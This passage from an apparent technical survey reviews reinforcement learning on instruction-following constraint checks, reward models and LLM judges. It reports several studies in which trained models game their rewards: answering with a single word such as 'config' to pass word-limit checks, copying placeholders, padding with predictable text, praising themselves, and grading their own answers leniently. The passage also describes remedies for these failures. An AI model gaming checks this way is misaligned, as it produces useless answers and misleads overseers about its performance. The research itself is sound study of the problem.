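Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the large gap between models' IFEval and IFBench scores to overfitting on IFEval's 25 constraint types. The gap also partly reflects difficulty, because they chose the IFBench constraints to be challenging. Their training experiments give better evidence of overfitting. In one, they trained and tested a model on the same constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. The model consistently scored lower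 than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. A model can evidently learn a constraint for some numbers without fully learning it for others.

Models trained on five or six constraints per prompt did better than models trained on up to three, although no IFEval prompt has more than three.

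The main experiment started from the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint from before its developers' own RLVR stage. The table compares that checkpoint with the finished Tülu 3 and with the same checkpoint after GRPO training on constraint checks.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Finished Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
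| Trained on constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The newly trained model scored almost ten points higher than the finished Tülu 3 on IFEval. The gain on IFBench matters more, because the model had not trained on those constraints. On constraints that govern individual words, such as using only words with a prime number of letters, accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Arithmetic scores barely fell, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than a third. AlpacaEval 2 consists of ordinary requests with no added constraints, so the difficulty of satisfying constraints cannot explain that fall.

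Leading commercial and open models show a similar pattern. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had several of them answer the IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored the answers from 1 to 10. All the models did well on the requests alone. Adding a constraint lowered their scores, most of all for the models that met the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it met the constraint with "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00.

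Comparing different companies' models cannot show that constraint training caused this. Yoon and colleagues also compared three OLMo 3 models before and after RLVR. Each model met more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers. However, OLMo 3's training also covered other tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

In a controlled experiment on small models, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and the Tülu 3 checkpoint. The training data were 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of checks passed. Averaged over the five settings, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

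The best evidence that training lowered quality more than compliance required comes from prompts on which the model had already met the constraints before training. It had no need to change those answers, but their quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. One prompt asked what a Python function does and required that the response repeat no word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7. After training, it answered "config", which also passed but scored 1. On prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average.

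In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked how such answers develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the IFTrain data with an all-or-nothing reward and checked its responses to held-out prompts every ten steps. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of the responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, the model wrote "China" and received the full reward.

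A short answer is a safe way to satisfy many constraints because it is unlikely to exceed a word limit, repeat a word too often or include a forbidden one. A model can satisfy other constraints with different tricks, such as writing a long string of numbers inside nested quotation marks instead of solving a counting problem. The flower shop response was long only because its prompt set a minimum length.

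### Adding a preference reward or an intent check

Methods without reinforcement learning gain little from the same checks. Pyatkin and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without generating new ones during training. On the same prompts and from the same checkpoint, DPO scored 79.67 on IFEval and GRPO scored 89.65. Researchers have therefore tried to repair the reward rather than abandon reinforcement learning. The next table applies four such repairs to the soup drafts. In this example, all three recipes count as good answers, and the last repair adds three content requirements, such as listing the ingredients.

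| Reward | 130 words, commas | 92 words, bold ending | 95 words, all met | Closing phrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With preference reward | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| With intent check | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With likelihood band | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| With content requirements | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Pyatkin and colleagues' own repair uses a reward model trained on human preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the checks and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

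$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A response's quality counts only if it passes at least one check, and a good answer then gets 1.5 more than a poor one. When $V$ is the share of checks passed, this 1.5 is more than all the checks together are worth, so even the 130-word recipe scores higher than the bare closing phrase.

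The AlpacaEval 2 score then fell only from 33.5 to 31.6, but most of the progress on constraints disappeared. IFEval rose by 5 points instead of 11, and IFBench by 4.5 instead of 19. Shorter training may explain some of this difference, since the run lasted 1,100 steps and Pyatkin and colleagues mention 2,000 for their other experiments.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) made quality a condition of the reward instead of a bonus. Their example is a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, where a model can meet the format constraint by copying the placeholder "<<title>>". They prompted an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, to identify what the user wants and decide whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 only if the response passes this intent check and every constraint check.

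The bare closing phrase now gets no reward, but the 92-word recipe with the bold ending gets none either. Such a strict reward needs prompts of suitable difficulty, so Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only the prompts for which one to four responses passed. Without this selection, the final IFEval score was 4.6 points lower.

Separate trap prompts measure reward hacking by tempting a model to copy placeholders, fill lists with dummy entries or repeat a character to reach a required count. The intent check cut the share of trap prompts on which the model used such a trick from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only programs as checkers, the share peaked at 65.74%. The trap prompts are not used in training, so the model is not rewarded for avoiding these traps in particular. However, they can only detect tricks that someone has thought of.

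With the intent check, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 72.64% to 83.73% on IFEval, and the 32-billion-parameter model from 79.48% to 87.43%. Without it, IFEval accuracy reached 90.0% but the hacking rate was high, so the benchmark alone would have made the worse model look better. The check also requires running a second model as a judge throughout training. Guo and colleagues used eight GPUs for the judge, in addition to the eight that trained their smaller models.

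### Keeping answers likely under the request alone

Yoon and colleagues wanted a repair without a judge. They start from the probability of a response $y$ given both the request $x$ and the constraints $c$, which Bayes' rule splits into parts:

$$p(y|x,c) = \frac{p(c|y,x)\,p(y|x)}{p(c|x)}$$

The denominator does not depend on the response, so the best response maximises

$$\log p(c|y,x) + \log p(y|x)$$

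The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraints, and the checkers are used in its place. The second is how likely the response would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. For example, "Config" is an unlikely answer to a question about a Python function. Ordinary constraint training leaves out the second term, so nothing in the reward stops that likelihood from falling.

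To estimate the second term, Yoon and colleagues take the model as it was before training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, show it only the request, and average the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens of the response:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

Strictly, Bayes' rule uses the sum rather than this average. But every extra token lowers the sum, so rewarding it would strongly favour one-word answers. The average avoids that bias but introduces another, because adding predictable text can raise it indefinitely.

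Yoon and colleagues found this when they rewarded the average directly in Qwen3-1.7B. The average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical probability of a token went from about 22% to 51%, but the model did this by repeating itself. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than the 2.16 it reached when trained on the checks alone.

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), therefore rewards a band of likelihoods instead of the highest possible value. Before training, the model writes one response $y_0$ to the request with its constraints and another, $y_1$, to the request alone. Their average log-probabilities, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, both measured under the request alone, are the limits of the band. If $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is

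$$r(y) = \begin{cases} r_{\mathrm{ver}}(y) & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ r_{\mathrm{ver}}(y) + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\mathrm{ver}}(y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response below the band may be a poorer answer than the model gave before training, so it gets no bonus. A response above the band is more predictable than the model's natural answer and earns no reward. If the two limits are in the wrong order, responses up to $\ell_1$ keep the ordinary reward and the rest get zero.

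Even a small bonus can matter when responses would otherwise have equal rewards, though in the soup example the bare closing phrase still earns more than the 92-word recipe. Suppose four responses all pass their checks and only one lies in the band, so that their rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the first has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, however small the bonus. This probably explains why CALIF worked with every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

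Both limits were needed to maintain quality, which was 4.01 in Qwen3-1.7B with both in place. It fell to 3.51 without the upper limit and to 2.16 without the lower one, as low as with the checks alone.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality was 4.59, compared with 4.51 before training. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half the 18-point gain from ordinary constraint training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well than CALIF. In Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22% to 23.00%, while CALIF raised it to 28.78%.

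CALIF needs no additional model during training. It requires only two reference responses per prompt and at most one extra pass of each new response through a model already in memory. But it measures how closely a response resembles the model's own earlier answers, not how good the response is, and it works only if those answers were good.

The evidence that CALIF preserves quality also depends on LLM judges. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scores above, and in 1,500 direct comparisons it preferred CALIF's responses to those from ordinary constraint training 1,065 times, with 213 ties. CALIF also did better on three broader benchmarks that grade responses against lists of requirements, including some that no program can check. It improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary constraint training did so in only 14.

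Yoon and colleagues also gave the 0.1 bonus to responses that an LLM judge scored above average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu 3 model scored 5.43 for quality and met 26.89% of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.78% for CALIF. The judge used the same prompt as the final evaluation, which favours the judge-based bonus on quality.

### Putting content requirements inside the reward

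Goldstein and colleagues changed the task itself. Each prompt in their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and most constraints apply to a single section. One prompt asks for an overview of the ice hockey world championships. Its history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. It must also explain where the championships came from and why they matter to the sport. Programs check the first two requirements, and an LLM judge checks the other two. If $s$ is the share of outline requirements met and $b$ the share of all others, the reward is

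$$r = 0.1\,s + 0.9\,b$$

Goldstein and colleagues write that a response which meets every formatting constraint without being a meaningful document scores close to zero. This is true of a response that only copies the outline, but language, letter case and word counts belong to the 90% along with the content. If every section had two checkable and two content requirements, like the one on history, a meaningless text that met all the checkable ones could earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The reward limits what a model can gain by ignoring the content, but does not remove the incentive to satisfy the easy checks first.

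In practice, the answers did not collapse. During training on LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. Documents are longer than answers to chat requests, which makes the two runs hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on prompts without outlines, which are closer in form to IFTrain, and again saw no collapse. They acknowledge that the topics still differed. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B after 180 steps.

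| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Bench is LIFT-Train's matching test set, so the large gain there is unsurprising. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which are independent benchmarks with broader requirements, LIFT-Train raised scores by less than a point and IFTrain lowered them by one or two. The content requirements seem to have prevented damage more than they taught a general skill, and they removed almost all of the IFBench gain.

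They also made the reward depend on a judge again. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma-4-31B, with human labels for 305 pairs of a requirement and a response. The judge wrongly rejected only 6 of the 227 responses that people accepted, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that people rejected. These error rates give a value of about 0.40 for $J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$, the measure used for answer checkers. The judge was given only the relevant section of the document in this test. When it was given the whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78.

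## Rewarding open-ended answers with judges and reward models

No program can check whether an essay would persuade a town council to close a street to cars. The reward for open-ended tasks like this comes from a reward model or an LLM judge, and another judge usually grades the finished system. If both favour the same trait, such as length, a higher grade may mean only that the answers have more of that trait.

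### Learning a score from preferences

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors by the results of their contests. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

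$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen essay scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Both values depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. A fixed threshold, like the 7 that Pyatkin and colleagues used, therefore makes sense only for a particular reward model.

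The loss depends on which response won, but not on why it won. If people chose the longer response more often than not, a model can lower its loss by learning to favour length. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct one 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

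To measure this weakness, the benchmark includes every right and wrong response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 chose the right one only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance.

One remedy is to have the reward model reason in writing before it chooses between two responses. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares such models with others trained on the same data to choose immediately. Written reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% on comparisons that test reasoning. On ordinary chat, it changed that model's accuracy little (from 86.0% to 87.7%) and slightly hurt a larger model. Written reasoning seems to help most when there is an error to find.

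### Turning a request into questions

An LLM judge can give a response an overall score, compare it with another response, or answer the yes/no questions in a checklist or rubric. These questions are often weighted. The table shows an invented rubric for the essay, along with two drafts. The first draft cites accident figures that its writer made up, while the second is honest but has no figures.

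| Question | Weight | Invented figures | No figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ask the council to close the street to cars? | 3 | yes | yes |
| Does it give figures about this street? | 3 | yes | no |
| Does it answer an objection from shopkeepers or drivers? | 2 | yes | yes |
| Does it mention the cost? | 1 | yes | no |
| Does it say anything false? | −1 | yes | no |

A response earns the weight of each desirable property it has and of each undesirable one it avoids. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge answers yes to question $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight, the reward is

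$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The dishonest essay gets 0.9 and the honest one 0.6, even though the judge answered every question correctly.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a checklist works better than a single verdict. The variance of one yes/no verdict can be as high as 1/4. The average of $K$ verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, or 0.05 for five questions. However, averaging gives partial credit to responses that fail part of the request. The errors also may not be independent, because a judge impressed by an essay's tone may be too generous on every question.

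In one set of experiments, checklist rewards from a separate judge improved IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points. When the model graded its own responses without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, because grading leniently was an easier way to increase the reward than writing better responses. More generally, judges can be led to approve empty answers.

### From verdicts to a win rate

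The length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval 2 comes from a logistic regression that Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted preference is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term compares the general strength of the two models. In the middle term, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. If the middle term is 0.6 and the other two add up to −0.4, setting the middle term to zero lowers the predicted preference from 55% to 40%.

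The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, but it does not fully remove the influence of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts. For each one, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's response with a baseline's on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because judges can favour a position. A Bradley–Terry model, now applied to language models instead of single responses, turns the resulting 1,000 verdicts per model into a win rate. Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the density of headings, bold type and lists.

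*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* tests style control by changing only the instructions to Llama 3.1 70B. Asking for more detail raised the model's raw score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. Asking for more Markdown hardly changed the raw score (44.9) but lowered the style-controlled score to 34.9. Style control uses a regression to correct for the average effect of formatting, so it can overcorrect when the judge did not reward the formatting.

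Length control also rests on the debatable assumption that longer answers win because of padding. Some win because they contain more useful information, and a regression on length cannot separate the two effects.

### A preference shared by the reward and the judge

Suppose the quality and length of a model's essays vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is the sum of the two. Best-of-16 then returns an essay that scores about 2.5 above average, with quality and length each contributing 1.25. The measured gain is 2.5 if the judge also adds the two, but 1.25 if it ignores length. If the essays did not differ in quality, the judge that adds the two would still measure a gain of about 1.8. Random errors by the judge would not inflate the average in this way, because they are independent of the reward model's selection.

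This seems to have happened on AlpacaEval's leaderboard of March 2024. One entry was a small open model that used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4, but its responses were more than twice as long. After length control, the open model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran the most direct test, which was to replace the reward model with a measure of length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on three kinds of data. In one set of runs the reward came from a learned reward model. In the other it was

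$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens, whatever they say. The table shows how often LLM judges preferred each result to the starting model. The last column involves no further training, only choosing the longest of eight responses.

| Data | Learned reward model | Length reward | Longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
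| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The learned reward models did no better than the length formula. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the reward increase remained for web questions, against 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

The judges were responding to more than length. On web questions, they preferred the responses from length training, which averaged 118 tokens, to the longest of eight responses, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that, during length training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding and favoured more descriptive answers. The experiment does not settle whether the answers improved, but it shows that a win rate of 58% is no evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length. These were small models from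 2023, but the same control is easy to run on any new method.

A reward and a judge can both favour features other than length. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. After training on instruction following, the model with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, the model with the self-praise bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

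Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares the planted preference, but the evidence is thin. The difference is two points, and when they repeated the experiment on medical questions, the self-praising model scored lower on Arena-Hard too.

They have better evidence on which preferences a model learns to exploit. In the instruction-following runs, the model began exploiting certain favoured words at step 116, a favoured format at step 301, and self-praise at step 478. This order matches how often each feature had appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. A feature that often appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them, much like the trigger phrases that Egashira and colleagues planted in an arithmetic checker.

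One safeguard is to use a different judge for the final test. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. Neither of the other two judges put itself ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. This eases the concern that judges favour their own answers, but the three could also agree because they all favour long answers. Another option is to combine judges. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together had a 96.5% correlation with the human ranking, compared with 93.2% and 95.2% respectively when used alone. Combining judges helps with the biases particular to each, but not with those they share.

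Human votes avoid this circularity, but people also favour length and formatting, so Chatbot Arena publishes its own style-controlled ranking. Style control adjusts only for the features it includes, and self-praise is not among Arena-Hard's four.

### Reward hacking under rubrics

A rubric should leave less room for such tastes because it specifies what the judge should look for. Several 2026 studies tested how well this works when a model trains on the judge's scores.

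In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that omits something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then graded the responses with the same rubrics.

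The judge's mistakes were measured by taking the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the last checkpoint and calculating the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or was only loosely on topic.

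A better judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Since the judges were the same, their general tastes cannot explain the reversal. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

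This probably happened for the same reason that the invented accident figures were favoured. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation, and they did not retrain with different weights. They also checked the panel of LLMs against human experts only on individual criteria, not on its overall preference for the untrained model.

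Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training in *Rubric Dropout*. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, then had both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs twenty times as much, grade answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose, but a judge's bias against something the model did increasingly often could.

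Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is a reliable target. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, which keeps them comparable under GRPO. Late in training, this raised the scores given by the stronger judge by up to 3 points on medical questions and up to 7 on science questions.

Dropping rubric criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the largest model trained on science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The full-rubric run peaked at 67.5%, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. Stopping the full-rubric run near its peak would therefore have given a higher score than dropout, if the budget allowed for using the stronger judge to find that peak.

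Mahmoud and colleagues offer a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Language models often write the rubrics, which adds another source of error. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, used requests for a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support. Rubrics from eleven models scored an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, though such rates depended heavily on which model decided that an answer was unsupported. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training, which would complement measures such as dropout.

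### Splitting constraints between code and a judge

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) splits constraints between code and a judge, as Goldstein and colleagues do. Code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else. Each gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

They trained a Tülu 3 checkpoint, from before its developers' preference training, on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The table compares the full method with versions that omit parts of it.

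| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge checks all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge checks only its own share | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code checks only its own share | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code and a judge that does not reason | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Multi-IF tests models in conversations of several turns, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraints, including style and content. The combination did best on the first two benchmarks. On CFBench, the judge alone scored a point higher, so Peng and colleagues overstate the result when they write that removing any component makes the model worse.

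When only code checked the constraints, the trained model scored below the starting checkpoint on CFBench. The comparison is somewhat unfair to code, because only the judge could check about 78% of the constraints in the training data, and the model received no reward for meeting them. When the judge checked every constraint, the model came within three points of the full method on IFEval, although language models are poor at counting words. Reward also rose faster during training in this version than in the others. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because a judge is easier to exploit than code.

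Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with a larger model that does not reason lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. But reasoning is slow, and waiting for QwQ-32B's judgments took about 80% of each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate QwQ-32B needed one GPU instead of eight, and the model trained with it still scored 80.0 on IFEval.

Training on constraint checks alone had lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model by more than a third. With the combined reward, the score of Peng and colleagues' model rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though it started from a much weaker checkpoint and had more room to improve. A second model, which already reasoned before answering, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The training judge and the AlpacaEval judge come from different companies, so the first model's gain is unlikely to reflect a judge's bias towards its own style, but both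 judges could still have scored fuller answers higher.

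## Methods of searching over responses

A search over the responses of a fixed model can fail because the model never writes a good response, or because the system does not pick a good one that the model wrote. More samples help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

### How often a good response appears

If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

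$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$, this is 5% for one attempt, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. A benchmark score averages over many problems, though, and most benchmarks mix easy problems with hard ones. Both benchmarks in this invented example have an average success rate of 5% on a single attempt:

| Benchmark | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves every problem 5% of the time | 5% | 56% | 96% |
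| Model solves a tenth of the problems 41% of the time and the rest 1% | 5% | 23% | 53% |

On the mixed benchmark, the model almost certainly solves the easy tenth within 16 attempts, and further attempts at those problems achieve nothing. The remaining gain must come from problems it solves once in a hundred tries. In general, pass@k is a concave function of $p$ (its graph bends downwards), so its average over problems of unequal difficulty is lower than its value at the average $p$.

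Very hard problems can change the shape of the whole curve. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts would be

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 64 attempts, 1.5% of the problems would remain unsolved, and halving that share would take another 65 attempts. If the model solved every problem half the time, one more attempt would halve the share. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this slow decline for the open Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate within $k$ attempts, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare, fell exponentially with $k$. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power of $k$, because the models had single-attempt success rates close to zero on many problems.

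### Choosing among finished responses

A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer among N samples, needs no reward. A reward-weighted vote also groups matching answers, but it adds up the scores in each group instead of counting responses. If response $i$ has answer $a_i$ and score $s_i$, the total for answer $a$ is

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, define $s_i$ as the lowest score a process reward model (PRM) gives any step of the response. If every score is 1, the formula gives an ordinary majority vote.

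In the next example, also invented, a model makes six attempts at the kennel problem. Bold type marks the winner under each rule.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 (correct) | 0.80, 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 | **1.50** |
| 49 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | **3** | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 56 | 0.90 | 1 | **0.90** | 0.90 |

Majority voting selects a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one, while best-of-N can select a wrong answer because a single response was scored too highly. For weighted voting to select a wrong answer, the answer usually has to be both fairly common and fairly well scored.

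Majority voting stops improving beyond a certain number of samples, because it converges on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 10% of the time. With 64 samples, at least one is right 96% of the time, but the vote will usually return a wrong answer.

Both kinds of vote need answers that a program can match, which rules out proofs as well as recipes and essays. If the program fails to recognise that two forms of an answer are equivalent, it splits the vote between them.

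Best-of-N needs only a score for each complete response, so it suits both mathematics and instruction following. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used best-of-16 to test whether its scores predict how well reward models choose responses. 113 reward models ranked responses from an early Tülu 3 model on GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and three other benchmarks. Their scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the average accuracy of the responses they chose. The correlation was weaker on IFEval, so a reward model that picks good solutions to mathematics problems may be worse at picking responses that keep to a word limit.

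Selection can still help a lot with instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that writes a rubric for each request and can use tools to check responses against it. Choosing from 16 responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge selected ones that averaged 85.1 on IFEval and 60.3 on MulDimIF, another instruction-following benchmark. This was 9.8 and 11.1 points better than a single response, while the strongest rival selector gained about six points on each. The study's upper limit is the score reached when the benchmark's own checker selects the response. A deployed system would have such a checker only if someone had written a program for every constraint.

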